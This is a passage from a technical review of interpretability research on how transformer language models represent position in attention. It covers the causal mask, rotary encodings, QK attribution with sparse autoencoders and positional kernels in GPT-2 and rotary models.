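The reported ratios for whole models also conflict with the ratios for their layers. If the ratio is at least 0.50 in every layer of Llama 3.2 3B, it can't be 0.35 for the whole model. Mistral's ratio rises from about 0.5 in the first layer to about 0.9 in later ones, yet its whole-model ratio is 0.12. Qwen's whole-model ratio of 0.09 is also below the range for its layers.

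Removing the mask also does not make all positions equivalent. Every softmax then has 256 terms, but the first token has neighbours on only one side. If a head's weights halve with each step in both directions, a token's weight on itself is about 1/3 in the middle of the text but 1/2 at the start. The ends of the text therefore still provide information about position, much as the edges of an image do in rotary vision models. The models were also trained with the mask, so they may behave unusually without it.

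Ruscio and colleagues therefore give good evidence that absolute position affects attention in rotary models, mostly within the first 25 tokens, but their percentages for how much of this effect comes from the mask are not reliable.

They also disabled the rotation while keeping the mask, and leakage rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2, so the rotation isn't the source of the leakage. The increase is harder to interpret because leakage is a share of the total variance. Disabling the rotation removes the variance due to offset, so leakage can rise even if the absolute variance it measures does not.

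### Replacing BOS and removing one direction

Ruscio and colleagues also tried to locate the position information within the residual stream. In Llama 3.2 3B with the mask removed, they replaced the BOS embedding with that of a random token. Leakage at positions 0 to 4 fell by about 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068.

Their explanation is that position 0 attends only to itself, so its activation is the same in every text and gives later tokens a fixed reference. They confirmed that this activation doesn't vary between texts in the normal model. But they replaced BOS in a model without the mask, where position 0 attends to the whole passage and its activation depends on the text. The experiment shows that BOS contributes to leakage at the start, but the proposed mechanism can't be the full explanation under those conditions. The explanation is further complicated by the rise in leakage to 0.147 when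 they overwrote position 0 at every layer with an average activation from the middle of the same text.

In Llama 3.2 1B, with the mask in place, removing from one layer the direction that best predicts a token's position reduced mean leakage over all positions by only 3%. Disabling the 52 heads that attend most strongly to the sink reduced it by 8%, but disabling 52 random heads reduced it by 17%.

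The 40% and 3% figures are compatible because they come from different models and measure different things. The 40% figure covers only the first five positions, where leakage is highest, while the 3% figure is an average over the whole passage. A direction that predicts position well from 0 to 255 may not be the one that separates position 0 from position 4. Removing the predictive direction at a single layer also leaves earlier heads unaffected and allows later layers to recompute position.

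### Removing rotary encoding after pretraining

Another way to find out what rotary encoding contributes is to take it away and let the model adapt. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, trained models with about 500 million parameters on 16 billion tokens. They removed the rotary encoding at different points and continued training without it:

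| When they removed rotary encoding | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.77 |
| After about 8 billion tokens | 22.42 |
| After about 14 billion tokens | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

A model trained mostly with rotary encoding thus needed only about 2 billion more tokens to do as well without it. Gelberg and colleagues repeated this with existing models. For SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens, fewer than 5 billion tokens of further training restored over 95% of its benchmark performance. The adapted model also handled long texts better, finding a hidden number 75% of the time at twice its original context length, compared with 48% for the original model with rescaled rotations.

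After the change, the model can get information about order only from the causal mask and the tokens. This is evidently enough for it to predict as well as a rotary model. But the result doesn't show that the rotary model was already computing absolute position, because it could have learned to do so during the extra training. It also doesn't show that the adapted model uses absolute position, since it may have learned to estimate relative offsets instead.

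The poor result for the model that never had an encoding seems to come from slow learning, since the finished models can work without one. Gelberg and colleagues show that on a run of identical tokens, a model with no encoding spreads its attention evenly and gets no gradient for its query and key matrices. A rotary head gives different weights to different offsets even then. A new model is close to the identical-token case because its token embeddings start as small random vectors and so are fairly close together. They prove that position-dependent attention develops slowly from this start without an encoding.

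Removing rotations from a trained model without retraining it shows how much the model relies on them. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) tested this on a 380-million-parameter rotary model by disabling two neighbouring groups of frequencies at a time. Disabling the most damaging pair reduced average accuracy on six retrieval tasks from 27.72% to 21.57%, but changed accuracy on commonsense questions by only 0.03 percentage points. Any absolute position information in the model's residual stream was not enough to make up for the lost rotations in retrieval without retraining.

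Researchers could usefully train SAEs on each model that Gelberg and colleagues adapted, once just before it loses rotary encoding and again after it has adapted. If features for absolute position became stronger or more sharply tuned, this would suggest that rotary encoding had made them less necessary. If they stayed the same, the rotary model probably had them for other reasons, such as recognising the start of the text. A control model that keeps its rotary encoding would need the same extra training.

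### What a distributed signal means for a dictionary

Removing one direction had only a weak effect, so Ruscio and colleagues conclude that position information is spread over many directions. Their conclusion could mean either of two things, which have different consequences for a sparse dictionary.

The position means may follow a curve through several dimensions, as Song and Zhong found. In Llama 2, removing one of about nine dimensions would leave the other eight. A dictionary can still learn such a signal, because at any one position it is a fixed vector. Suppose this vector has length $3\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the SAE's penalty for each active feature, and is spread equally over nine perpendicular directions. A feature for one of these directions reduces the squared error by $\lambda$, which only offsets its penalty. A feature that points along the whole vector reduces the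 error by $9\lambda$ for the same penalty. The dictionary should therefore learn features for stretches of the curve. If the curve bends slowly, a few broad features would be enough, like those that separate early tokens from late ones in Gemma 2.

Alternatively, the signal may lie along different directions in different documents. A flexible probe could perhaps still read the position, and attention scores could still depend on it, but averaging over texts would cancel it out. A dictionary would then have no common direction to learn, and might represent position only in combination with particular content or leave it in the reconstruction error. Removing a single direction would have little effect in either case, so the 3% result can't distinguish them.

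For the same reason, removing one position feature would be a poor test of whether a rotary model uses position. A better experiment would replace the whole position-specific part of the activation at one position with that from another, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Leaving the first few tokens unchanged would avoid one obvious way of damaging the attention sink, and measuring the sink's share of attention would show whether it had survived. Changes of the same size in random directions would show how much of the effect comes from general damage. None of the experiments above makes such a replacement for absolute position in a rotary model, so it remains unclear whether such a model uses the difference between, say, positions 200 and 800.

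## Attributing position-driven attention in models with learned position embeddings

In GPT-2, an attention score depends only on the residual stream at the two tokens, and the stream contains the position vectors. Researchers can therefore split the score into parts and measure how much comes from position. In the first layer, they can do this almost exactly from the model's weights. With a sparse dictionary, the result is harder to interpret, because a simple preference for attending to the previous token is spread over many pairs of features, and part of it can end up in the reconstruction error.

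### Multiplying out the score

QK attribution, the method that Kamath and colleagues developed, starts from an SAE trained on the residual stream. The SAE describes the stream at each token as a sum of active features, a fixed bias $b$ and an error $\varepsilon$:

$$x_m = \sum_i f_i(x_m)\,u_i + b + \varepsilon_m$$

Here $u_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, the score is $x_m^\top M x_n / \sqrt{d}$, where $M = W_Q^\top W_K$. Substituting the sum for both tokens and multiplying out gives

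$$x_m^\top M x_n = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_m)\,f_j(x_n)\;u_i^\top M u_j \;+\; \text{terms containing } b,\ \varepsilon_m \text{ or } \varepsilon_n$$

With 20 active features at each token, each side has 22 parts, so the score is a sum of 484 terms. A researcher ranks the terms by size and reads the labels of the largest pairs.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku processes a text that mentions Aunt Sally. Some heads at "Sally" attend to the "Aunt" before it, and their scores come mainly from "first name" features at "Sally" paired with "title preceding name" features at "Aunt". This pairing explains why the heads attend more to titles than to other words. But if the text mentioned several people with titles, every title would match, and the pairing would not explain why the heads at "Sally" attend to the nearest one. Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter in such cases and leave the question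 to future work.

The ranking can also mislead, because attention depends on how a token's score compares with the scores of other tokens. A query feature paired with the SAE's bias on the key side adds roughly the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels anything added equally to all scores. Such a term can top the list yet have almost no effect. Comparing the terms for two tokens better explains why a head attends to one more than the other. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the terms at every token, but have no automatic way to find the competing tokens that matter.

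Before computing queries and keys, GPT-2 normalises the vector by subtracting the average of its coordinates, dividing by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applying a learned scale and shift. Only the division by $\sigma$ requires an approximation, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector. QK attribution records the value of $\sigma$ on the prompt and treats it as a constant.

### Four groups of terms in the first layer

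The first layer needs no dictionary, because its input $t_m + p_m$ is already a sum of content and position. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, multiply out this sum for GPT-2 small. They absorb the linear parts of the normalisation into the weights and keep $\sigma$ explicit. Apart from an amount that is the same for every attended token, the result is

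$$\sqrt{d}\,s_{mn} = \frac{t_m^\top M t_n + t_m^\top M p_n + p_m^\top M t_n + p_m^\top M p_n}{\sigma_m \sigma_n} + \frac{a^\top t_n + a^\top p_n}{\sigma_n}$$

The vector $a$ comes from a learned constant that GPT-2 adds to every query. Its two terms therefore depend on the attended token but not on the attending one. The other four terms form these groups:

| Query side and key side | Term | A preference it could express |
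|---|---|---|
| Token, token | $t_m^\top M t_n$ | "iens" attends to "sap", which together make "sapiens" |
| Token, position | $t_m^\top M p_n$ | A full stop attends to the start of the text |
| Position, token | $p_m^\top M t_n$ | Late tokens attend to newlines |
| Position, position | $p_m^\top M p_n$ | Every token attends to its neighbours |

The "sapiens" example is real. For the query token "iens", head 7 gives " sap" a higher token-token score than any other item in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. (Heads and layers in this section count from zero.)

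To find out which terms matter, Kamoda and colleagues removed each from the scores in turn and measured how much the attention weights changed. Removing the two mixed groups changed the weights less than removing the others. Two position terms together favour nearby tokens. The term $a^\top p_n$ rises steadily with $n$, so it is highest for the most recent tokens, because the causal mask hides later ones. The position-position term rises and falls in waves, but is also high near the attending token.

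For a token at position 500, these two terms alone predict head 7's average attention on web text fairly well. They fail for head 1, which mostly attends to copies of the current token. Head 1's token-token scores range from about −50 to 100, while its position-position scores range from about −40 to 0.

The small mixed terms suggest that GPT-2 processes position and content largely separately, and evidence from later layers supports this. Song and Zhong measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.05 between the position and context parts of GPT-2's activations. This low similarity would not keep the two separate if $M$ mapped one to the other, but in the heads of layer 6, the largest off-diagonal entries of $M$ lie within the few dimensions that position occupies.

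The position terms still depend slightly on the words, through $\sigma_n$. In one informal analysis of GPT-2's first layer, the normalisation scale stayed between 0.15 and 0.175, so treating it as constant usually introduces little error. Position 0 is an exception because its vector has an unusually large variance, which Kamoda and colleagues argue helps make the first token an attention sink. The unnormalised position score there is negative, so dividing it by a larger $\sigma$ brings it closer to zero and raises it above the scores at other positions. An attribution with $\sigma$ held constant would include the higher score but not show that normalisation caused it.

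### How absolute positions give a relative offset

A preference for the previous token depends on the offset between two tokens, but GPT-2's position vectors each describe one token's absolute position. A head can convert one into the other if the vectors have a regular arrangement. Suppose they lie on a circle, with an angle $\omega$ between neighbours:

$$p_n = (\cos \omega n,\ \sin \omega n)$$

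Let $M$ be the matrix that rotates a vector by one step, so that $M p_n = p_{n+1}$. The position-position score is then

$$p_m^\top M p_n = p_m^\top p_{n+1} = \cos\big(\omega(m-n-1)\big)$$

The score is largest when $n = m-1$, the previous token. If eight positions make a full turn, a query at position 5 scores 0.71 with itself, 1 with position 4, 0.71 with position 3 and 0 with position 2. A query at position 7 has the same scores with positions 7, 6, 5 and 4. The absolute positions cancel because one step along the circle is the same rotation everywhere. Rotating by three steps instead would make the head attend most to the token three places back.

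But GPT-2's position vectors follow a helix that takes about 512 tokens to complete a turn, so the cosine is almost flat around its peak. Each token advances the angle by only 0.7 degrees, so the previous token's neighbours score just 0.0075% less than the previous token. Multiplying the cosine by a constant $A$ sharpens the peak, but $A$ would have to be about 9,200 to give the previous token twice the attention of each neighbour. The largest token-token scores that Kamoda and colleagues report for head 1 are about 16 after division by $\sqrt{d}$.

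It is much cheaper to use the side of the wave, where it is steepest. If $M$ puts the peak a quarter turn ahead of the attending token, the causal mask hides the peak, and among the visible tokens the score falls with each step back:

$$A\cos\big(\omega(m-n) + \pi/2\big) = -A\sin\big(\omega(m-n)\big)$$

Now $A \approx 56$ is enough to halve the attention with each step back near the attending token. But the score starts to rise again more than 128 tokens back, so the head needs another term, such as the steadily rising $a^\top p_n$, to keep the scores of distant tokens low. The current token also scores higher than the previous one, so something has to suppress it.

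An informal 2023 study of GPT-2 small found this pattern in several early heads. In head 2 of layer 2, for example, attention scores rise towards later positions but drop at the current token. The drop occurs because the head responds negatively to tokens that match the current one, which also explains why these heads have trouble when a word occurs twice in a row. Previous-token attention in such a head therefore combines a positional slope with a content term. Ranking only the terms for the previous token would miss the negative term at the current token, without which the head would mostly attend to the current token.

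The learned vectors are also not the only source of position information for these heads. When the study gave each group of ten neighbouring tokens the average of their position vectors, the main previous-token heads kept almost the same attention patterns. Early layers apparently use the causal mask to add finer position information to the residual stream. Head 11 of layer 4 attends to the previous token about a hundred times as strongly as to all other tokens together, but it failed at tokens that the study had prevented from attending to their predecessors in layers 0 to 3. Tracing GPT-2's original position table is therefore not enough to attribute attention to position beyond the first layer.

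### The same offset in a sparse dictionary

With the circle, one matrix is enough to express a preference for the previous token at every position. A dictionary like the one in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* replaces the circle with about 50 features, each active over a short stretch of the first 128 positions. If each stretch overlaps only with the stretches on either side, two neighbouring tokens can activate the same feature or adjacent ones. Over the whole context, the preference for the previous token then involves 148 pairs, made up of 50 pairs of a feature with itself and 98 ordered pairs of adjacent features.

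Only a few of these pairs are active on any one prompt. If the attending token at position 60 and the attended token at position 59 both activate the features "around 58" and "around 61", there are four pairs. They would have labels such as "around 61 with around 58", and none of the labels would identify the attended token as the previous one. If each pair adds 1 to the score, each also ranks below a content pair that adds 2, although position contributes twice as much in total. Summing all the position pairs before ranking would correct the order. Arranging the pairs in a table by the centres of their stretches would show the offset as a diagonal band.

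Adding up the feature pairs doesn't recover anything the dictionary fails to reconstruct. On a circle with 512 positions, one feature pointing at position 60 can reconstruct the vectors for positions 50 to 70 almost perfectly. But moving from one position to the next changes the vector almost entirely at right angles to the feature's direction. The feature therefore misses over 98% of the squared difference between neighbouring positions, and the steep side of the wave depends on this difference. In such a dictionary, the feature pairs would explain why a head attends to the general neighbourhood, while the error terms would explain why it prefers the previous token.

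This problem is less serious the more the features overlap. When two are active at once, the ratio of their activations can encode a position between their centres, which preserves much of the fine distinction between nearby positions. Researchers could measure the loss by plotting the sum of the error terms against the attended position. A steady slope would mean that the dictionary had left part of the position signal in the error.

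Position features appear in attributions for GPT-2. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for pairs of input features that explain the output of individual heads. For one output in layer 0, which responds to "then" after an earlier "If", the strongest pair has an attention score of 0.132. Two lower-ranked pairs combine the features for positions 69 and 81 on the query side with "Both" on the key side, with scores of 0.074 and 0.073. The scores come from the weights alone, so they don't depend on whether the features are ever active together. The sequences in the study had only 64 tokens, so the features for positions 69 and 81 would have had little chance to affect its results.

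Friedman and colleagues also searched for key features that a head both attends to and copies. They recognise that this method will tend to miss purely positional attention. For example, if a head copies an adjective from the previous token, position features may determine where it attends, while content features determine what it copies. They add that position could work against content, as when a positive pair of "If" and "then" features competes with a negative pair of position features because the two words are far apart. They leave describing such rules to future work.

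One remedy is to train the dictionary on attention. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes two dictionaries for GPT-2 small, one for queries and one for keys, trained to reproduce a layer's attention weights. A second round of training removed feature pairs that weren't needed to reproduce the weights, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000 of about 69 million possible pairs. The model performed nearly as well with the reconstructed attention. A small difference between neighbouring positions would affect the training loss if it changed where a head attended, whereas an ordinary SAE could leave it out. The post discusses features for names, dates and BOS, but not position, so it is unclear how these dictionaries represent an offset.

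Other methods split the score without a dictionary. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, use the singular value decomposition of each head's QK matrix, which turns the score into a sum of at most 64 products of one query direction and one key direction. They usually needed 20 or fewer to account for a score, and often only two or three. For the ideal circle, two are enough:

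$$\cos\big(\omega(m-n-1)\big) = \cos(\omega m)\cos\big(\omega(n+1)\big) + \sin(\omega m)\sin\big(\omega(n+1)\big)$$

This is far more compact than 148 feature pairs, but the directions differ between heads and lack the labels that a dictionary provides. Franco and Crovella also used prompts of only 14 to 20 tokens, over which GPT-2's helix hardly turns. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead look for small subspaces with a recognisable meaning. A subspace is a natural unit for position because it can contain a whole curve.

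### Positional kernels

A positional kernel summarises a head's preference for position in a single curve. Informal work on GPT-2 from 2025 defines it by splitting each key into a part $P_n$ that depends only on position and a remainder $E_n$ that depends on content. Exponentials turn sums into products, so the attention weight becomes

$$A_{mn} = \frac{K_m(n)\,c_m(n)}{\sum_{j \le m} K_m(j)\,c_m(j)}, \qquad K_m(n) = \frac{\exp(q_m^\top P_n/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le m}\exp(q_m^\top P_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad c_m(n) = \exp(q_m^\top E_n/\sqrt{d})$$

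$K_m$ is the kernel. In the first layer, it is the attention pattern the head would have if every token were the same word. Suppose the kernel gives the previous token a weight of 0.5 and a token twenty places back 0.01. The distant token can get as much attention as the previous one only if its content factor $c$ is 50 times as large, which requires a content score 3.9 higher.

The kernel combines all the terms with position on the key side, including those that pair the query's token with the key's position, so it could change with each query. In practice its shape barely changes, which is consistent with the small mixed terms that Kamoda and colleagues found.

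For the first layer, the author computed $P_n$ from the position table. For later layers, the estimate of $P_n$ is the average key at position $n$ over about 500 texts. This average also includes the average content, but if that is the same at every position, the softmax cancels it. The kernels fall into three types, all of which occur in the first layer:

| Kernel | First-layer heads | Typical reach |
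|---|---|---|
| Local, with sharp decay | 3, 4, 7 | About the previous 5 tokens |
| Slow decay | 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | About 50 tokens in most of these heads |
| Nearly uniform | 5, 11 | The whole text so far |

Heads that seem to do the same job can have different kernels. Heads 1, 5 and 10 all attend to earlier copies of the current word, but heads 1 and 10 attend more to recent copies, while head 5 attends almost equally to near and distant ones. To compare heads throughout the model, the author used an effective token count, $1/\sum_n K_m(n)^2$, which equals $k$ for a kernel spread evenly over $k$ tokens. Local kernels are common in the third and fourth layers. Three heads in layer 5 that continue repeated text have nearly uniform kernels, as expected, since they must find a match anywhere in the text.

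The assumptions weaken after the first layer, so the author treats kernels in later layers as a heuristic. Average content differs between positions, most obviously at the first token, which often serves as an attention sink. The author therefore left out the first few tokens. A head may also follow something like the current sentence's number, which varies between texts at the same position, so averaging would blur it. If head 11 of layer 4 finds the previous token by matching information that earlier heads have copied forward, the match depends on the particular words. Averaging the keys would remove that match and make the kernel look much less sharp than the head's actual attention.

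Song and Zhong took a similar approach, using position means of the residual stream for both query and key. In over 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position-position part of the score is highest at the current token for more than 80% of positions. Position means change smoothly, so nearby tokens also score highly, which produces local attention. The means had a similar low-dimensional structure when Song and Zhong ran GPT-2 on computer code, so they don't seem to depend much on the kind of text.

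### Taking position out of the dictionary

A reader of the 2024 post on query and key dictionaries proposed handling position separately from the start. The worry was that dictionaries might learn features that mix position with meaning, for example one for "dog" late in a text. The reader thought that even cleanly separated position features would probably make the results harder to interpret. To test for mixing, the reader suggested calculating how much of the variance in each feature's activation position explains:

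$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_m\big(\operatorname{mean}(f_i \mid m)\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(f_i)}$$

If every feature had a share near 0% or near 100%, the dictionary would have separated position from content well.

The test is simple, but it can miss the position-dependent features it is meant to find. Suppose "dog" makes up one token in a thousand, and a feature has activation 1 on "dog" in the second half of the context and 0 otherwise. Position explains only 0.05% of this feature's variance, because most of the variance comes from whether the token is "dog". The test would therefore classify the feature as purely content-based, even though its activation on "dog" depends entirely on position.

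A better version of the test would also calculate how much variance the token explains and how much only its combination with position explains. In this example, the token explains about half and the combination nearly all the rest. For a dictionary at GPT-2's input, researchers could calculate this exactly by going through every token at every position. In later layers, they could compare the same passage at different places in the context. A feature for the distance from the last newline would also get a low share, so a low share doesn't rule out boundary-relative position.

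Separating position is best justified in the first layer, where $p_m^\top M p_n$ is a known table for each head and replaces all the position pairs without reconstruction error. In later layers, a researcher could subtract the position mean from the stream and train the dictionary on the remainder. The score would again have four groups, with kernels for the positional part and labelled features for content. The main risk is that position means also include content that typically changes through a document, so subtracting them could hide a real content feature inside the kernel.

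Another comment on the post describes removing position by running the model twice on the same text with randomly shifted position vectors, and training the dictionary to predict the queries and keys of one run from the other. The dictionary could not predict anything that depends on the shift, so it would learn to leave out absolute position. A separate term for relative offset would then go into the table of feature pairs. Because both runs use the same text, changes in content over the course of a document would not be a problem. But GPT-2's attention sink depends on the vector for position 0, so a shifted run could behave abnormally for reasons unrelated to the dictionary.

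### A position signal that depends on "and"

Some signals that seem to encode position actually encode information about the words. A well-known example comes from how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "After John and Mary had lunch, John handed the bill to". To answer "Mary", the model has to pick the name that occurs only once. Earlier work found that certain heads detect the repeated "John" and pass on a signal that points to where it first occurred. Later heads then attend less to that name and more to "Mary". Researchers took this to mean that the model tracks the positions of the names, but they did not work out what the signal was.

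*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) trained SAEs on the outputs of GPT-2's attention layers and removed features one at a time. In layer 5, three features notably affected the model's preference for the right name. All three seemed to respond to a repeated name according to whether it had first appeared before or after "and". This suggested that the model tracks the name's order relative to "and", rather than its absolute position or the distance between the two mentions.

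They tested this without using the SAEs. At the second "John", they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 with outputs from a different prompt. The new prompt had other names and extra text both at the beginning and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its preference for the correct name, on a scale where deleting the outputs counts as 0%. When the new prompt differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", the model retained 43%.

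The 93% is good evidence that neither absolute position nor the distance between the mentions matters much here. The 43% is harder to interpret. Kissane and colleagues take it to rule out a general signal such as "second name in the sentence", because such a signal should have survived the change of conjunction. But almost half of the effect survived, so the model may also use a more general cue, or treat "alongside" partly like "and". The prompts also came from a few fixed templates, and the model may use other cues in other sentences.

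An informal account of the same work used QK attribution to examine how a later head uses the signal. It followed one path from layer 5 to the query of head 9 in layer 9, which attends to names. In the "John and Mary" order, a query feature for "repeated name that came before 'and'" pairs with a key feature for "name after 'and'" and raises the score at "Mary". In the "Mary and John" order, a query feature for "repeated name that came after 'and'" pairs with the same key feature and lowers the score at "John". Eight such pairs explained 62% of the variance in this part of the score over 100 prompts, while all the terms that included a reconstruction error explained about 15%.

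Subtracting position means would leave most of this signal in place, because "and" can occur anywhere in a text. The signal would then count as content, even though it determines which of two places the head attends to. Here a dictionary explains the attention better than a positional kernel would, because the dictionary's labels identify the word the choice depends on.

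## Attributing position-driven attention in models with rotary encodings

In a rotary model, the same two features can raise an attention score when their tokens are adjacent and lower it when the tokens are three apart, because the head rotates its queries and keys by position before comparing them. QK attributions still sum to the attention score if they include the rotation, but each feature pair's contribution then varies with the offset between the tokens instead of being a single number. A head can also attend to the previous token without any feature that varies with position. The attribution then assigns this behavior to a constant term, whose label doesn't show the offset.

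### A curve for each feature pair

An SAE splits the residual stream into features, a bias and an error, just as in GPT-2. The difference is that a rotary head has a rotation matrix between $W_Q$ and $W_K$. If feature $i$ is active at the attending token $m$ and feature $j$ at the attended token $n$, the pair contributes

$$\frac{f_i(x_m)\,f_j(x_n)}{\sqrt{d}}\;\, u_i^\top W_Q^\top\, R_{n-m}\, W_K\, u_j$$

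In GPT-2, the product of directions and matrices was one fixed number for each head, apart from normalisation. With rotary encodings, it depends on the offset $\Delta = m - n$.

To see how it changes, consider one rotary frequency $\theta_\ell$, which turns two of the head's dimensions. In those two dimensions, feature $i$ produces an arrow on the query side and feature $j$ an arrow on the key side. Let $a_\ell$ be the product of the arrows' lengths, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, and let $\varphi_\ell$ be the angle by which the key's arrow is ahead of the query's before rotation. Adding up all frequencies gives the curve

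$$c_{ij}(\Delta) = \sum_\ell a_\ell \cos(\theta_\ell \Delta - \varphi_\ell)$$

which the two activations then scale. A head of width 128 has 64 frequencies, so 64 lengths and 64 angles describe the whole curve, however long the text is. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) proves that in a head that rotates all its dimensions, the score of a fixed query and key always has this form, and so do sums and differences of such scores. Adding up many feature pairs therefore gives another curve of the same kind.

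This makes position harder to separate from content than in GPT-2. As *Geometry without Position?* (2026) points out, a rotary encoding has no position vector to split off. Gu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2026) that rotary encoding makes position and content interact directly by multiplying them. On an artificial task that required combining the two, rotary encoding did significantly better than the other encodings they tested.

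### A previous-token head without position features

Suppose a head uses a single frequency of 1 radian per token, the fastest in the standard setup. Every token has the same query and the same key before rotation, and the key is 1 radian ahead of the query. If the product of their lengths is 8 after division by $\sqrt{d}$, the score is

$$s(\Delta) = 8\cos(\Delta - 1)$$

The score peaks at the previous token because the query has turned 1 radian more than that token's key, which cancels the key's lead. The scores at offsets 0 to 3 are about 4.3, 8, 4.3 and −3.3, so a token at position 3 gives the previous token 95% of its attention.

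No feature in this example varies with position. The shared query and key come from a part of the residual stream that is the same for every token, and an SAE would normally put that part in its bias $b$. QK attribution then credits the whole score to the bias on the query side paired with the bias on the key side:

$$\frac{b^\top W_Q^\top\, R_{n-m}\, W_K\, b}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In GPT-2, a researcher can ignore a term that involves only constants, because the softmax cancels it. In the rotary head, the bias-bias term also involves only constants, but it varies with distance, from 8 at the previous token to −3.3 two tokens further back. Ignoring it would remove the entire explanation of the head's position-driven attention.

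Leaving out the rotation would cause a different error. The product of the unrotated query and key is $8\cos 1$, or about 4.3, so the attribution would give every token the same score. This error is easy to detect because the terms would not add up to the model's score.

The position features in Gemma 2 2B's dictionaries are therefore not needed to explain why a head attends to the previous token. Such a head could work even in the first layer, where the residual stream contains only token embeddings.

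### Why the head needs slower frequencies

A single frequency can't keep attention on the previous token in a longer text, because its scores repeat, here about every 6.3 tokens. The token seven places back scores 7.7, almost as much as the previous token. The token 45 places back scores 8.0, the same as the previous token, because it is almost exactly seven periods further back.

A slower frequency can tell these offsets apart. Suppose the head adds a second term, $8\cos(0.1(\Delta-1))$, which also peaks at the previous token but turns ten times more slowly:

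| Offset | 1 radian per token only | With 0.1 radians per token added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 12.3 |
| 3 | −3.3 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 7.7 | 14.3 |
| 45 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| 64 | 7.9 | 15.9 |

With the slower term, the token seven places back gets 18% as much attention as the previous token, down from 73%. The token 45 places back gets almost none. But both terms are near their peaks again at offset 64, so the head needs an even slower frequency to suppress attention there. With the standard formula, a head with 32 rotating dimensions has frequencies of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token, among others. At 0.001 radians per token, the rotation covers only about 2 radians over 2,048 tokens, so it never repeats within a context of that length.

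The fast frequency is still necessary because the slow ones hardly distinguish neighbouring tokens. At 0.1 radians per token, offsets 0 and 1 differ by only 0.04. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found that heads in Gemma 7B that attend to the current or previous token mostly rely on the highest frequencies.

### Constant queries and keys in real heads

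Real queries and keys vary from token to token, but in many heads they share a large constant part. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found heads in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B that on average give at least 10% of their attention to one particular offset of less than 5. When they replaced the documents with random tokens, most of these heads still gave that offset at least half as much attention as before, so the preference doesn't depend on meaningful text.

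In each model, a single direction accounted for an average of over 90% of the squared size of these heads' queries or keys before rotation. However, Cheng and colleagues require this of only one of the two. If the queries are constant but the keys vary, the attended token can still change the height and the peak of the curve.

The source of the constant part seems to differ between models. In Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings share a common direction, which these heads pick up in the first layer. An SAE could represent this direction with its bias or with a feature that is active on almost every token. Qwen2.5 adds trained bias vectors to its queries and keys. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these are large enough to dominate, although one sentence in their paper describes the measured sizes the other way round. Because the query and key biases never enter the residual stream, a dictionary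 trained on the stream can't contain them, so QK attribution for Qwen2.5 needs separate terms for them.

*TriAttention* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce the memory a model needs for earlier tokens, measured this constancy more widely. It divides the length of the average query by the average length of the queries, so a value of 1 means that all queries point the same way. About 90% of the heads in Qwen3 8B scored above 0.95. A score of 0.95 still leaves room for queries to vary with content. If all queries have the same length, a typical query at that score differs from the average by about 31% of its length.

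*TriAttention* then used only the average query and key of each head to predict how its scores change with distance. The predictions had an average correlation above 0.5 with the actual scores in models from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In a head with a correlation of 0.5, the prediction explains about a quarter of the variance in the scores, so a preference for certain distances is common but rarely explains the scores fully.

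### Rotary offset features

The slow frequencies in real models often carry large constants too. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, averaged the unrotated queries and keys in each head and plotted each frequency's contribution over distance. Jonasson calls a pair of dimensions that rotate together a "rotary feature", which is different from a feature in a sparse dictionary.

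In Phi-1, a small code model, the fastest frequency is 1 radian per token. In the heads with the largest average keys at this frequency, the angle between query and key is about 1 radian, which puts the peak at the previous token, as in the worked example.

A rotary offset feature has a different job. Its contribution is lower at every later distance in the context than at distance zero, so it reduces the scores of distant tokens. This requires a frequency that doesn't complete a full turn within the context length $L$, and a large enough lead for the key:

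$$\theta < \frac{2\pi}{L}, \qquad \varphi > \pi + \frac{L\theta}{2}$$

(Jonasson's printed cosine formula has the opposite sign for the rotation, but the bounds and the previous-token example fit the sign used here.)

In one Phi-1 head, the largest such feature contributes about −35 at distance zero, or −4.4 after division by $\sqrt{d}$. If its frequency is 0.001 radians per token and the key is 4.2 radians ahead, just above the bound, its scaled contribution would fall to about −8.9 at a distance of roughly 1,060 tokens and return to −4.9 at 2,048. The drop of 4.5 would cut attention at 1,060 tokens by a factor of about 90.

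Jonasson removed this feature from the head's computed curve. At distances up to about 50 tokens, the curve only rose by a constant, which the softmax cancels. Further away, the remaining frequencies came close to their starting value at several distances, so the head would have attended to distant tokens. Jonasson used the average query and key and did not remove the feature from the running model, so the effect on the model's predictions is unknown.

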